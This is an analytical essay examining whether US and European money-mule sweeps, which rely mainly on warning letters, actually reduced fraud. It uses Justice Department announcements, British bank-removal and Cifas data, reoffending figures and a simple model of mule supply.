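Between 2019 and 2021, the total and the number of letters each rose by about 4,150, while the number of people charged stayed at just over 30. Letters therefore account for all of the growth that the Justice Department announced in 2021 as "Doubling Last Year's Enforcement". Prosecutors charged about 5% of the mules in round 2 but less than 1% in each of the last three rounds.

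The share of letter recipients who met an agent also seems to have fallen. In 2018, agents interviewed about 300 mules and served 300 letters. In 2019, they held more than 550 interviews and served more than 500 letters, so most recipients probably met an agent. In 2020, they served about 2,000 letters but held only a little over 450 interviews. Even if everyone they interviewed also got a letter, more than three-quarters of the recipients had no interview. The announcements after 2020 don't give the number of interviews. Agents used the interviews to find out who was directing the mules, which they couldn't learn just by serving a letter.

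The record is weakest on money recovered, because only the 2021 announcement gives a national total. That total was nearly $3.7 million, including both seizures and money that people returned voluntarily, or about $780 for each of the 4,750 mules. It was little more than the combined amount that two average suspects on the FBI's 2018 list had moved. The Eastern District of Texas, one of the 92 federal districts in the 2020 round, recovered nearly $150,000 that year and took action against at least 13 mules.

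### Why the American and European totals don't match

EMMA's participants report how many mules they identified, whether or not anyone contacted them. US agencies report how many mules they took action against, nearly always by sending a letter. In autumn 2021, when the two operations ran at the same time, EMMA reported 18,351 mules and the US agencies reported 4,750. Because the counts measure different things, they don't show that Europe had four times as many mules or that its police were four times as good at finding them.

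In the first US round, the FBI's search of bank reports turned up 6,000 suspected mules, but the Justice Department reported action against just over 400. Counting every suspect would have made its total about 15 times as high. EMMA's participants haven't defined an identified mule, so its totals may count all suspects, only people who faced action, or something in between.

Arrests are also hard to compare. EMMA reported about 10 arrests for every 100 mules in 2021, while US prosecutors charged fewer than one for every 100. European police may well be harsher on mules, but these figures compare arrests with charges, and some European forces arrest people to whom American agents would probably just send a letter. US prosecutors also charged people who did more than move money. One defendant the Justice Department listed in 2021 had pleaded guilty to defrauding elderly people by posing as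 a special agent of the Social Security Administration.

### Whom prosecutors charged

The largest sum in the announcements comes from a Massachusetts case in the fifth round. Prosecutors allege that a man who ran an accounting business created dozens of shell companies and, from 2019, opened about 80 bank accounts in the names of 65 companies. He allegedly laundered about $35 million for clients who paid him fees. If the allegations are true, stopping him took as many accounts away from criminals as sending letters to 80 people with one account each. His were also business accounts, which can probably receive larger payments without raising suspicion.

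In the sixth round, prosecutors in New Jersey charged five people as couriers in a grandparent scam, in which callers pretend that a relative is in jail and needs money. The couriers allegedly went to victims' homes under false names, collected cash and handed over fake receipts. Others then sent the money to the Dominican Republic. The five seem to be the American defendants in a larger indictment that also names 11 people from the Dominican Republic, five of whom had been extradited by mid-2024. In this case, at least, prosecutors charged people well above the couriers, but the announcements don't show whether the couriers led prosecutors to them.

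Three men in Missouri, who allegedly used college students as couriers, deposited about $7 million in cashier's cheques into a single account between March 2020 and July 2023. In North Carolina, prosecutors charged two men with laundering more than $4.5 million from romance scams and frauds against companies.

Outcomes are hard to find because the Justice Department announced most of these cases soon after filing charges. The 2021 announcement is an exception because it includes two guilty pleas in Texas. One was from the false Social Security agent, and the other was from a defendant who admitted using fake identities to open bank accounts for fraud proceeds. The Justice Department hasn't published the number of convictions for any sweep.

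### Is a letter the right response?

Letters cost little to send. An official who briefed reporters in 2021 argued that whenever a mule stops, fraudsters abroad have to spend time and effort replacing what they have lost, so the government can hinder them considerably with few resources of its own. Riley, who reported the briefing, also quotes an official who acknowledged that many fraudsters were moving to cryptocurrency, a shift that letters to bank account holders do not address.

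Letters are also a fairer response to people who have been deceived, and the US Department of Justice described them in 2024 as a way to educate and deter such mules. Barnacle said prosecutors had been reluctant to bring cases against mules who might be victims. A prosecution would punish a lonely 75-year-old for believing a lie, and a jury might well refuse to convict. With a letter, she at least hears from someone other than the fraudster that the story is false, and the letter becomes evidence if she ignores it.

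In the first three rounds, the Justice Department reported actions "to halt the conduct" of mules, but a letter stops a mule only if the recipient obeys it. In 2021, Turner said the campaign had halted "hundreds" of mules worldwide, although the same announcement reported action against 4,750. He may have been speaking loosely, but taken literally, his estimate would mean that most of the letters had failed or that nobody knew whether they had worked.

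The Justice Department claimed in 2023 that investigations had shown these campaigns to reduce fraud, but it named no investigations and gave no figures. It hasn't published how many letter recipients stopped moving money. The closest thing to a follow-up is Barnacle's 2019 remark that 15% of the people agents had interviewed were still acting as mules. That figure covers the small first round, in which agents met the mules face to face. There is no similar figure for the thousands of people who later received letters.

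An agency that wants a bigger total can send more letters to less active mules, which takes far less work than building a case against someone with 80 accounts. There is no evidence that anyone did this deliberately, but the total would have risen in the same way if they had, so it is a poor measure of how much the programme hurt fraudsters.

### What has happened since May 2024

The Justice Department does not appear to have announced a seventh round. By late November 2026, two and a half years had passed since the sixth, much longer than any earlier gap. The public campaign seems to have stopped, though agents may still serve letters in ordinary investigations.

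The Consumer Protection Branch, which coordinated the programme, has also gone. In 2025 the Justice Department decided to disband it by 30 September, according to a law firm's summary, Foley's *DOJ Launches New “Enforcement & Affirmative Litigation Branch,” Replacing Consumer Protection Branch* (2025). The branch had handled both criminal and civil cases, according to another law firm's note, Mayer Brown's *DOJ Eliminates the Consumer Protection Branch* (2025). That made it well suited to a programme that could respond to a mule with either.

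The new branch has different priorities. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Creates New Civil Division Enforcement & Affirmative Litigation Branch* (2025) mentions deceptive trade practices by technology companies, defective imports, false claims about medicines, and lawsuits against states and cities that obstruct federal policy, but not money mules. The reorganisation can't fully explain why the sweeps stopped, because a round on the programme's spring schedule would have finished around May 2025, four months before the old branch was due to close. Staff may already have been leaving by then, or the department may have lost interest.

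Federal fraud enforcement has continued, and more of it now targets organisers abroad. The Justice Department's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), which covers fraud and abuse against older people in the year to June 2025, counts 283 enforcement actions against 608 defendants. It also describes joint operations with Indian police that led to more than 215 arrests in 2024, eight times as many as the year before. The FBI has since extended this cooperation to Ghana and Thailand.

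The shift went further in 2026. In March, President Trump ordered a government-wide crackdown on scams, and in April the Justice Department set up a National Fraud Enforcement Division. STL.News' *DOJ Expands Nationwide Crackdown on Fraud* (2026) lists health care, government, tax and trade fraud as the division's stated priorities, so it isn't an obvious choice to take over the mule sweeps. A separate Scam Center Strike Force targets the large compounds in Southeast Asia where criminals run online scams. In September, it acted against Xinbi Guarantee, an online marketplace for scammers, and restrained $52 million in cryptocurrency in a day, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026).

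On 24 November 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that the wider crackdown had produced more than 400 cases against over 800 defendants since March. The FBI said it had seized nearly $17 billion from scam centres, thousands of times what the mule sweep recovered in 2021. Help Net Security's *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (2026) adds that the operation dismantled more than 29 compounds and that 30 defendants were extradited to the United States.

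The FBI also reported warning more than 11,000 Americans during this campaign. Those warnings went to people scammers were trying to rob, so they don't belong in the same total as the 14,400 letters that the mule sweeps sent to people who were moving the money.

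## Do mules who are caught or warned stop?

Neither EMMA nor the Money Mule Initiative appears to have published a reoffending rate. The nearest figure is Barnacle's 15%, the share of people interviewed in 2018 who were still acting as mules the next year. This figure can't show how many people stopped because of the letter, since many mules stop within weeks anyway and nobody followed a similar group who got no warning.

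### The people the FBI warned in 2018

Barnacle was speaking roughly ten months after the visits. By then, according to Bethencourt, the FBI was preparing to arrest dozens of people who seemed to have ignored the warning. A federal prosecutor in Ohio gave a similar figure in training slides for the U.S. Department of Justice (2020). He wrote that agents had interviewed 182 mules and served them with letters, and found only 16% non-compliant.

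The percentages nearly match, but 15% of Barnacle's 300 people is 45, while 16% of 182 is 29. Neither man explained how long agents had watched for new transfers, or what counted as continuing. Prosecutors charged just over 30 people in the second round, which could include most of those who ignored the first warning. But the Justice Department didn't report how many of those charged had been warned.

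Later claims give no numbers. In early 2021 the COPS Office, the Justice Department's community policing office, wrote that the "vast majority" of people stop after a letter. An article that officials wrote for NAAG that year used the same phrase and attributed the claim to follow-up checks. Arun Rao of the Consumer Protection Branch told Federal News Network only that most recipients "appear to stop". His wording is the safest, because agents see only what banks or victims report. The NAAG article recommends scheduling a search of FinCEN's database so that agents learn of any new bank report about someone they have warned. A mule who switches to collecting cash from victims may never appear in that search.

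Some people carried on after being warned, if the allegations against the California and Nebraska defendants are true. In 2021 the Justice Department also asked courts to restrain people it had already warned, according to a text published by ACL, the federal agency for older and disabled people. Prosecutors charged the California woman more than three years after her letter, so either she went back to moving money late or the follow-up checks were slow to find her. These cases can't show how often people carry on, because prosecutors charge so few mules of any kind.

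### How many would have stopped anyway?

The best evidence on how long mules stay active is British. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Home office, the UK's interior ministry, surveyed 99 people who had moved money and interviewed nine former mules at length. The 99 described 251 separate activities, 36% of which happened only once. All nine interviewees had been involved for less than a month. In some cases the recruiter stopped calling. One person moved £2,000, received £500 and never heard about moving money again.

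If mules usually finish that quickly, many of those on a list drawn from the past three months will have stopped before a letter arrives. The FBI's 15% is therefore consistent with letters stopping few mules or many. For example, agents might warn 1,000 mules and find 150 still active a year later. The letters would have stopped 50 people if 200 would have carried on without a warning, and 450 if 600 would have.

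The FBI's targets in 2018 were unusually busy mules, so they were probably more persistent than the British interviewees, which makes the 15% more impressive. But the FBI picked them because several banks had reported them within three months, and people chosen at their busiest tend to be less busy later even if no one intervenes. The people who got letters in later rounds were probably less active to begin with, so the 15% doesn't carry over to them either.

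The Home Office study doesn't provide the missing comparison. The researchers excluded anyone who was still moving money, so all nine interviewees had stopped. All were also unwitting mules, and none had received a "cease and desist" notice, the British equivalent of a warning letter. Police officers praised these notices in interviews, but Jeffreson and colleagues caution that only a full evaluation could confirm that the notices work. Getting a better sample the same way would be hard, because 159 initial contacts led to only nine interviews.

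In *Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention* (2019), the Dutch researchers Leukfeldt and Kleemans studied why mules had taken part and how they justified it to themselves. They used 112 statements by mules from 14 criminal investigations into phishing and malware networks. This helps explain recruitment, but statements taken during an investigation can't show what the mules did afterwards.

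### Who listens to a warning?

A deceived mule can stop as soon as they believe the warning. One of the British interviewees became suspicious when bank staff pointed out that the name on a recent transaction didn't match that of the former colleague who had asked for help. Another told their partner about their doubts, and the partner urged them to call the bank.

Recruiters work against such doubts, though, and a letter from the police has to be more convincing than a person who messages the mule every day. When one mule hesitated, the recruiter added them to a WhatsApp group where supposed employees vouched for the job. Another tried to leave and received a picture of their own passport and address.

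Mules under emotional pressure may believe the warning and still not stop. One woman's abusive partner recruited her after blocking her friends' numbers and letting her think they had blocked her. She stopped moving money only when she fled the relationship. A letter threatening prosecution would have given her another reason to be afraid without helping her leave. Romance fraud can put people under similar pressure. *Transnational Scam Predators and Older Adult Victims*, by Deem and Lande, an FBI victim specialist and a neuropsychologist, describes older adults as prone to repeated victimisation. Someone who keeps sending her own savings to a fake fiancé after her family objects may well keep forwarding other people's money to him after a letter.

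Paid recruits who know what they are doing have less to learn from a letter, except that the police have noticed them. They may also be the hardest to reach. Bank staff told the British researchers that mules who seemed unwitting usually answered questions and sent screenshots of the recruiter's messages, while those who seemed complicit tended not to reply.

If American agents have the same experience, the people who take the call and sign the letter are the ones most likely to stop even without a warning. The NAAG article also claims that a phone interview and a posted letter often work as well as a visit, which should be read with caution because agents may have phoned the easier cases. In that case, an agency could also lower its reoffending rate just by warning more deceived people and fewer paid ones, without making its letters more persuasive.

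### When is the fee worth the risk?

A student who got the same offer as the British interviewee would keep £500 for moving £2,000. A British court gave a 26-year-old man a 12-month community order and 280 hours of unpaid work, according to Beltrami & Company's *Warning Over Risks Associated With Acting as a Money Mule*. He had let fraudsters use his accounts for more than £9,800 in March 2016 and for another £18,000 that June. If the student received the same sentence and valued her time at £12 an hour, the hours of unpaid work would be worth £3,360 to her.

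In the Home Office survey, 3% of mules reported being arrested or charged. If the student puts her chance of punishment at 3%, the expected penalty is 0.03 × £3,360, or about £101, which is about a fifth of her £500 fee. Refusing makes financial sense only if she thinks the chance is above £500 ÷ £3,360, or about 15%.

The 3% is three people in a survey that doesn't represent all mules. It may well be too high for a single job, because respondents reported about 2.5 activities each and an arrest doesn't always lead to a charge. In England and Wales, 36 police forces recorded 14,493 arrests for money laundering but 7,735 charges between January 2020 and January 2025, according to UWE Bristol's *Most money laundering arrests involve people under the age of 30*.

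This calculation leaves out the criminal record and, more importantly, the bank's response. In the Home Office survey, 13% of mules had an account closed. After subtracting the expected £101, the student still gains £399. A 13% risk of closure would cancel that gain if losing the account cost her about £3,070 (£399 ÷ 0.13). Someone who can't get a mortgage for years could easily lose more than that. So for a recruit who knows the risks, the bank may be a bigger deterrent than the court. Similarly, a police officer told the researchers that teenagers were more horrified at not getting the latest phone on credit than at a criminal record.

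A warning letter can change a mule's estimate of the risk, though the penalty stays the same. If the student now puts her chance of punishment at 20%, the expected penalty rises to £672, even without counting the bank. She would then turn down £500 but might accept £700. If she comes to believe that the police only send letters, her estimate will fall again.

American courts can be much harsher. In Texas, two couriers who collected property from fraud victims got 63 and 97 months in prison, according to the Justice Department. Both were more involved than someone who makes one transfer for a friend, and prosecutors tied one of them to almost $7 million in losses. For most people, even a small chance of five years in prison would outweigh £500. But such sentences can only deter recruits who know about them and believe they could get one.

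Many mules never weigh the risk of arrest against the money, and a higher risk can't deter those who don't know they are committing a crime. In the Home Office survey, 80% of the activities began with a request from a friend, relative or romantic partner, known in person or only online. Wanting extra money for a better lifestyle was a reason for only 23%. One interviewee turned down the payment because they thought they were doing a colleague a favour.

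### Stopped, or shut out?

A mule may also stop because no bank will give them an account. In the UK, a bank that suspects a customer of fraud can file a marker with CIFAS, the national fraud prevention service, to warn other members. One interviewee learned that the marker would affect their credit for six years, and they couldn't borrow a couple of thousand pounds for new windows. A recruiter who needs a bank account has little use for someone with a marker, even if that person is willing to be a mule again.

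When mules stop because banks have shut them out, criminologists call it incapacitation, as opposed to deterrence, and it makes the effect of an arrest hard to see. If police arrest 100 mules, banks shut 60 of them out completely, and 10 of the other 40 go back to moving money, the reoffending rate is 10% overall but 25% among those who still had the choice. The arrests may have made no difference to the 60, because the banks would have shut them out anyway. Most cases start with a bank's report, so account closures and arrests often affect the same people at about the same time.

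Banks don't shut everyone out, however. Only 9% of the mules in the British survey had trouble opening a new account, and the California woman allegedly opened 11. Mules can also use cryptocurrency if a bank refuses them. In the survey, 16% of the activities used a cryptocurrency account the mule already had.

Criminals may still exploit or hurt people who have stopped muling, but a reoffending rate that counted only money transfers would record those people as successes. One support worker told the researchers that criminals push some young people into other work, such as drug dealing, once their accounts have closed. Another said criminals had stabbed a young man because he refused to do more for them after losing his account.

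### Do awareness campaigns change behaviour?

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of #DontBeAMule that tests whether fewer people became mules. Surveys have tested what people know about muling, and the results are poor. In March 2024, Ipsos asked 2,233 people in the UK about three invented cases of money muling. Only 18% recognised all three as illegal. The share was 12% among those aged 16 to 24 and 27% among those aged 55 to 75.

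Young people in the Netherlands don't seem to know much about the risks either. *Money Mules and Cybercrime Involvement Mechanisms*, bijzonderstrafrecht.nl's summary of a Dutch study, reports that they underestimated the consequences and that some thought it normal for recruiters to approach them. Without a survey from before the campaigns, we can't tell whether awareness has improved. It might have been even lower if the campaigns hadn't run.

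Even a large rise in awareness wouldn't prove that people behave differently. British police officers told Jeffreson and colleagues that university students were less likely to get involved after hearing that the money might come from human trafficking. The officers may be right, but they were describing how students reacted at a talk, and an offer to move money may come months later from a friend.

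Asking people whether they have been mules doesn't solve the problem. In the Dutch study, fewer than 1% admitted it, and others may have hidden it. If a campaign cut the true share from 1% to 0.8%, researchers would need about 35,000 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting the drop.

A more practical measure is whether people respond to recruiters. *Understanding cybercrime involvement* (Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2022) examines how Instagram users engaged with adverts recruiting money mules. Evaluators could place dummy adverts in several similar cities, run the awareness campaign in half of them, and compare the clicks. Clicking on an advert doesn't show that someone would transfer money, but it is closer to doing so than answering a poll is.

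The content of the warnings may matter too. Britain's National Crime Agency tells parents that mules "frequently end up with a criminal record". In the Home Office survey, 3% of mules had been arrested or charged, while 30% reported that nothing had happened to them. A teenager whose friends have been mules without trouble may not believe the warning. Closed accounts and refused phone contracts are less dramatic than arrest, but more mules in the survey had experienced them.

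### How to test a warning letter

Officers can't serve thousands of warning letters in one day, so some mules always have to wait. An agency could choose by lottery who waits. It would first set aside anyone it planned to arrest, then send half the letters in October and the other half in January. In between, it would count new bank reports and victims' complaints about both groups. If fewer people in the first group were still moving money, the letter would be the likely reason, because the lottery would spread people who were about to stop anyway, and people whose banks had shut them out, across both groups.

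Suppose 20% of mules continue if they get no letter and 15% continue if they get one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the agency would need about 900 people in each group. The 2021 round, with about 4,670 letters, was easily large enough. The agency could also have compared visits with phone calls, and deceived mules with paid ones.

The test has drawbacks. Some mules in the second group would move more stolen money while they waited, though that already happens to whoever is last on the list. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts. If mules switched to cash, bank reports would fall even though the mules were still working, which is why the victims' complaints matter.

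The FBI may already have the data for a rougher test, because in 2018 it visited suspects only if at least five institutions had reported them. Suspects reported by four institutions were probably much like those reported by five, but didn't get a visit. Comparing later bank reports on the two groups would give a first estimate of what the visits and letters achieved. The estimate would be imprecise, with only about 300 visits, but the comparison would at least include people whom nobody had warned.

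## Did the supply of mules shrink?

Even if every mule who got a warning stopped for good, criminals could recruit others. Finding out whether they have fewer mules overall requires a count that doesn't depend on what the sweeps caught. Two British bodies keep counts that come close to this. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and payment firms, collects the number of customers that firms remove for acting as mules. Cifas, the fraud prevention service whose markers can shut a mule out of banking, counts the cases its members report.

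British banks have removed more mules in recent years. The number reported to Cifas fell between 2022 and 2024, probably because firms reported a smaller share of the mules they found. A sweep is unlikely to have caused any drop in either set of figures. However, the figures are too erratic to reveal a small effect, and EMMA could only have had a small effect unless it deterred people from becoming mules.

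### Mules removed by British banks

UK firms removed more mules and closed more mule accounts after November 2023, when the last published round of EMMA ended. In the latest year for which the FCA has published a figure, 35 firms removed 222,173 customers as mules, 4.4% more than the year before. The largest banks closed 226,957 mule accounts in 2024, up 23% from 184,935 a year earlier, according to FCA figures quoted in Outseer's *Money Mule Accounts*. Rolfe's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* gives the same percentage.

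The figures aren't consistent with each other. A 4.4% rise to 222,173 implies about 212,800 the year before, 14,000 fewer than the figure for 2024. The FCA may have added or dropped firms, or one figure may cover a calendar year and the other a financial year. An earlier count is even harder to reconcile with the later ones. According to the FCA's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025), 25 firms removed 194,084 mules between January 2022 and September 2023. If banks removed 184,935 in 2023 at a steady pace, about 139,000 of those came in the first nine months, which leaves 55,000 for all of 2022. Removals would then have more than tripled in a year. More likely, the later figures cover more firms.

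They may also count some people more than once. Each firm reports the customers it has removed, so a mule with accounts at three banks could appear three times.

A longer series covers every customer whom banks dropped mainly because of financial crime, including mules but also others, such as people who committed benefit fraud. The figures come from the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request. The last column assumes that each year runs roughly from spring to spring.

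| Year | Customers removed for financial crime | Change | EMMA round that autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016/17 | 45,091 | – | 2 |
| 2017/18 | 72,699 | +61% | 3 |
| 2018/19 | 189,801 | +161% | 4 |
| 2019/20 | 229,350 | +21% | 5 |
| 2020/21 | 340,133 | +48% | 6 |
| 2021/22 | 343,350 | +1% | 7 |
| 2022/23 | 317,290 | −8% | 8 |
| 2023/24 | 408,218 | +29% | 9 |
| 2024/25 | 453,230 | +11% | none known |

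Removals rose tenfold in eight years and fell only once, in 2022/23, the year after round 7, the largest EMMA has run. Catching mules in that round can't account for the fall, which was about 26,000 customers in Britain alone, because the round identified only 18,351 mules across 27 countries. The round might have deterred many more people than it caught, but removals then rose by 29% in a year that had another round. A change in how banks treated some other kind of financial crime could explain both the fall and the rise just as well.

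### Why fewer mules appeared in the Cifas database

| Period | Mule cases | What Cifas counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over 39,000 | accounts with signs of muling |
| 2023 | about 37,000 | cases with signs of muling |
| 2024 | over 34,000 | suspected mule activity |
| 2025 | over 22,000 | cases in a new category for mules |
| January–June 2026 | over 13,000 | cases linked to muling |

The 2022 figure comes from the FCA's *Proceeds of fraud* (2023). The 2023 figure is calculated from Cifas' *Fraudscape 2025* (2025), which reports that the 2024 total was 8% lower than in 2023.

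The number of cases fell by roughly 5% to 8% a year until 2024, and EMMA ran in the autumns of 2022 and 2023. Of all the British figures, this fall comes closest to being evidence that the sweeps worked, but comparing it with the number of mules banks removed undermines that reading. In 2024, banks removed 23% more mules but reported 8% fewer cases, so the share they reported must have dropped by about a quarter.

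Firms have a lot of discretion over what they report. To file a case with Cifas, a firm needs evidence that the customer knew the money was, or might be, the proceeds of crime. Unwitting mules should therefore not appear in the database, and many others are left out because the firm can't prove what they knew. In 2022 and 2023, 25 firms removed 194,084 mules but filed only 37% of them. One firm filed 6% of its mules, while some filed more than 66%, so the number of cases depends partly on which firms find the mules.

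Some firms had policies of not filing certain cases, such as those involving particular age groups, small losses, or mules who received the money from another mule. The FCA reviewed a sample of mules whom firms had removed but not reported and disagreed with the firm in nearly a third of the cases. A change in one large bank's policy could shift the national figure even if the number of mules stayed the same. When filings fell another 17% in the first half of 2025, analysts attributed the drop to guidance on vulnerable customers rather than to less muling, according to Rolfe.

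The sweeps might temporarily raise the number of recorded cases, because banks that look harder for mules, or answer more questions from the police, will probably report more of them. Cifas (2023) recorded 17,286 mule cases in the first half of 2023, which leaves nearly 20,000 for the second half, when most of round 9 took place.

Cifas gave its members a separate category for mules in 2025, so that year's total is not directly comparable with earlier ones. Those had counted cases that firms filed for other reasons but that showed signs of muling. Cifas' *Fraudscape* for 2022, for example, found such signs in 68% of the cases in which customers had misused their own bank accounts. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 cases in the new category for 2025. That is well below the total for 2024, but firms probably still filed many mule cases under the older categories.

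Muling cases then rose by 69%, comparing the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). The rise looks alarming, but much of it may be relabelling. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of it to the new category and to better detection, and the other figures support this:

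- An increase of 69% to 13,000 implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. If both years use the new category, the second half of 2025 must have had more than 14,000. Cases would then have risen sharply while firms got used to the category and dipped slightly in 2026.
- Muling made up 30% of all cases in which customers misused their own accounts in the first half of 2026, so there were about 43,000 of those cases. A year earlier there were over 51,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Fuels Record Number of Fraud Cases*. The mule cases rose by more than two-thirds while the wider group they belong to shrank, as one would expect if firms were moving cases from one label to another.

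The fall before 2025 and the rise since then are therefore poor evidence of how the number of mules changed.

### One sweep beside a month of bank removals

At the latest rate, British firms remove about 18,500 mules a month. Round 9 of EMMA identified 10,759 mules in 26 countries over three separate months, as many as British firms remove in 18 days. Europol reported 18,351 mules for round 7, about as many as British firms remove in a month. All nine published rounds together equal less than three months of British removals, and all six American rounds, with about 15,000 actions, equal less than one month.

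A bank removing a mule is different from police identifying one. The bank closes only the accounts it holds itself, and the mule may have others elsewhere. Police can find the recruiter, search a home and seize a phone, which a bank can't do. If the 474 recruiters identified in one round had all stopped recruiting, that round could have done more good than its count of mules suggests. But the sweeps take far fewer accounts away from criminals than banks routinely do in a single country.

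The gap may be even wider. BioCatch, which sells mule-detection software, claims in *Detecting money laundering in the UK and beyond* that 257 client institutions reported nearly 2 million mule accounts in 2024. The company has a commercial interest in reporting a large number, and it misreports the FCA's review, attributing the 194,000 removals to 750 firms when only 25 made them. But even if four out of five accounts were false alarms, the remaining accounts, roughly 400,000, would be about 37 times the total for round 9.

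Banks have the same trouble with timing as the police. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a study from the Royal United Services Institute, a think tank, used data from Lloyds, a large British bank, on £7.2 million that left known mule accounts in the summer of 2024. Nearly 28% of the money paid into these accounts had gone within 15 minutes and another 25% within an hour, and less than 15% was still there after a day. Closing the account the next week stops the mule from using it again, but the criminals already have most of the money. Lloyds paid for the research, and other banks' customers may behave differently.

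### A simple model of mule supply

Mule supply is the number of people and accounts that criminals can use at a given time. It depends on how fast mules arrive as well as how fast they leave. Suppose that E people become mules each year. A fraction of the current mules leave for ordinary reasons, because they get bored, scared or shut out by their bank, at a yearly rate r. Sweeps remove more of them at a yearly rate h. If there are N mules, then (r + h) × N of them leave each year. Supply stops changing when that equals the number arriving:

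N = E ÷ (r + h)

The numbers below are invented. An exit rate of 1 means the average mule lasts a year, and a rate of 12 means it lasts a month.

| Illustration | New mules a year (E) | Exit rate (r) | Removal by sweeps (h) | Mules at any time (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sweeps | 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 100,000 |
| A sweep every year | 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | about 90,900 |
| The sweep, plus 10% more recruitment | 110,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
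| Mules last a month, no sweeps | 1,200,000 | 12 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Mules last a month, a sweep every year | 1,200,000 | 12 | 0.1 | about 99,200 |

In the second row, the sweeps catch about 9,100 mules a year, close to the number EMMA found in 2022, and supply falls by 9%. If recruiters then take on 10% more people, that reduction disappears, but the police could announce that they had caught 10,000 mules a year, slightly more than before.

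The last two rows are closer to the British evidence, in which all nine of the former mules interviewed for the Home Office had been involved for less than a month. When mules stop that soon, the same police effort reduces supply by less than 1%, because nearly all the mules caught were about to stop anyway. After a single sweep, supply recovers half of the loss in about eight months if mules last a year on average, but in three weeks if they last a month, a dip so short that it would hardly show in yearly totals.

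If publicity persuaded 1% of potential recruits to refuse, the supply of mules would fall by 1%, however long mules stay active. For mules who last a month, that would reduce supply more than the yearly sweep does. This is a reason to take awareness campaigns seriously, though nobody seems to have shown that #DontBeAMule persuades even 1% of potential recruits.

The model also gives a rough upper limit on how much EMMA could have reduced Britain's supply of mules by removing them. In the model, sweeps reduce supply by a percentage equal to their share of all departures. Even if all 10,759 mules in round 9 had lived in Britain and banks had not already removed any of them, the sweep would have contributed 4.6% of about 233,000 removals, with banks making the other 222,173. Its share of all departures would be lower, since many mules stop without anyone removing them, so supply would have fallen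 by less than 5%. The real fall would have been far smaller, because the mules lived in 26 countries and banks had reported many of them in the first place. The British figures have often moved by more than that in a single year, so they could not show an effect of that size.

The least realistic assumption is that E stays the same when sweeps remove mules. Recruiters look for as many mules as they need. If they always want 100,000 available and sweeps remove an extra 10% a year, they will recruit 110,000 people a year instead of 100,000, and supply won't shrink at all. Criminals would still have to spend more time and money on recruiting, so sweeps would raise what they pay for mules without reducing how many they have.

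Recruiters may be able to replace mules fairly easily, because they can draw on people who already have bank accounts. Westmore and Owen report that about 60% of the mule accounts at Lloyds were more than a year old, and about 20% more than five years old. They conclude that criminals prefer established accounts, at least at traditional banks. Stricter identity checks on new customers don't affect accounts that their owners opened honestly years ago.

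### Other recruits and other kinds of account

In round 9, Europol and its partners warned that some criminals were using refugees from Ukraine, elderly people and AI-generated identities to get accounts. The European Banking Federation said others gave young people gift cards or similar means of payment to buy goods such as electronics, then collected the goods. These recruits pass on stolen value without lending anyone a bank account, so a check on accounts would miss them.

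These examples show that criminals adapt, but they don't show that the sweeps caused the change. The announcement gives no case counts for any method and doesn't identify any recruits the refugees or pensioners replaced. War drove millions of Ukrainians abroad at about that time, and they needed bank accounts, so recruiters would have had a reason to approach them even without the sweeps. Criminals could also have added these methods while continuing to use the old ones.

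The evidence of displacement between types of account is better. Finextra's *Savings accounts see huge surge in mule-linked activity* says that reports of savings accounts receiving fraudulent or disputed money rose by 63% in a year, compared with 12% for current accounts. If reports for both types together rose by about 17%, as the article seems to indicate, then of every 100 reports in the first year, about 10 were about savings accounts and 90 about current accounts. The next year there would have been about 16 and 101. Current accounts would still have added more reports than savings accounts, so the article overstates the change when it describes mules as switching away from current accounts.

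Smaller payment firms receive far more than their share of stolen money. The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees British payment networks, found that firms outside the 14 largest banking groups handled just over 8% of instant bank transfers in 2023 but received 53% of the fraudulent ones. Experts interviewed by Westmore and Owen attributed this to weaker checks of new customers at firms trying to grow quickly. Figures for a single year can't show whether criminals moved to these firms because the big banks became stricter or had used them from the start.

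The evidence for a shift to cryptocurrency is weaker. In the Lloyds data, card payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and a similar service came to about £58,500, or less than 1% of the money leaving mule accounts. This is a minimum, because money sent to another bank first could have been converted to cryptocurrency later. Debit cards accounted for nearly a fifth of the outflow, and people at the bank expected that share to grow as checks on transfers tightened. But many of the card payments were for things like food and taxis, so the mules probably spent some of this money themselves instead of passing it to the organisers.

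The British figures show that mules use company accounts, but not whether that use has grown. Cifas lists business accounts, credit cards, prepaid cards and money transfer accounts among those affected in its new category, which started in 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare. The method isn't new, since the Massachusetts accountant who allegedly opened about 80 accounts for 65 companies began in 2019.

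An account in a stolen name is the closest substitute for a mule, because nobody needs to recruit its supposed owner. Cases of identity fraud involving bank accounts rose by 12% in 2024 and by another 10% in 2025, to over 63,000. Identity fraud as a whole fell by 3% in 2025, so bank accounts made up a larger share of it. Some criminals may have opened these accounts because mules had become harder to find. But criminals can also use them to borrow money they never intend to repay, and the Cifas announcements don't separate the two uses.

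Rathi (2026), in *Working together against financial crime*, a speech he gave as chief executive of the FCA, compared fighting financial crime in general to whack-a-mole: "One threat disappears. Another pops up somewhere else." He offered the comparison as a feeling that many in the audience would share. The limited evidence on mules points mostly to criminals avoiding stricter checks at banks. That makes sense if banks remove far more mules than the police do, because recruiters will notice closed accounts long before a police sweep.

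### Would there have been more mules without the sweeps?

Rising numbers don't prove that the sweeps failed, because supply might have grown faster without them. Suppose, in the model, that hardship and better online recruitment raise the number of new mules from 100,000 to 120,000 a year. With a yearly sweep, there would be about 109,000 mules at any time, compared with 120,000 without one. Someone who saw only the rise from 100,000 to 109,000 could wrongly conclude that the sweeps had achieved nothing.

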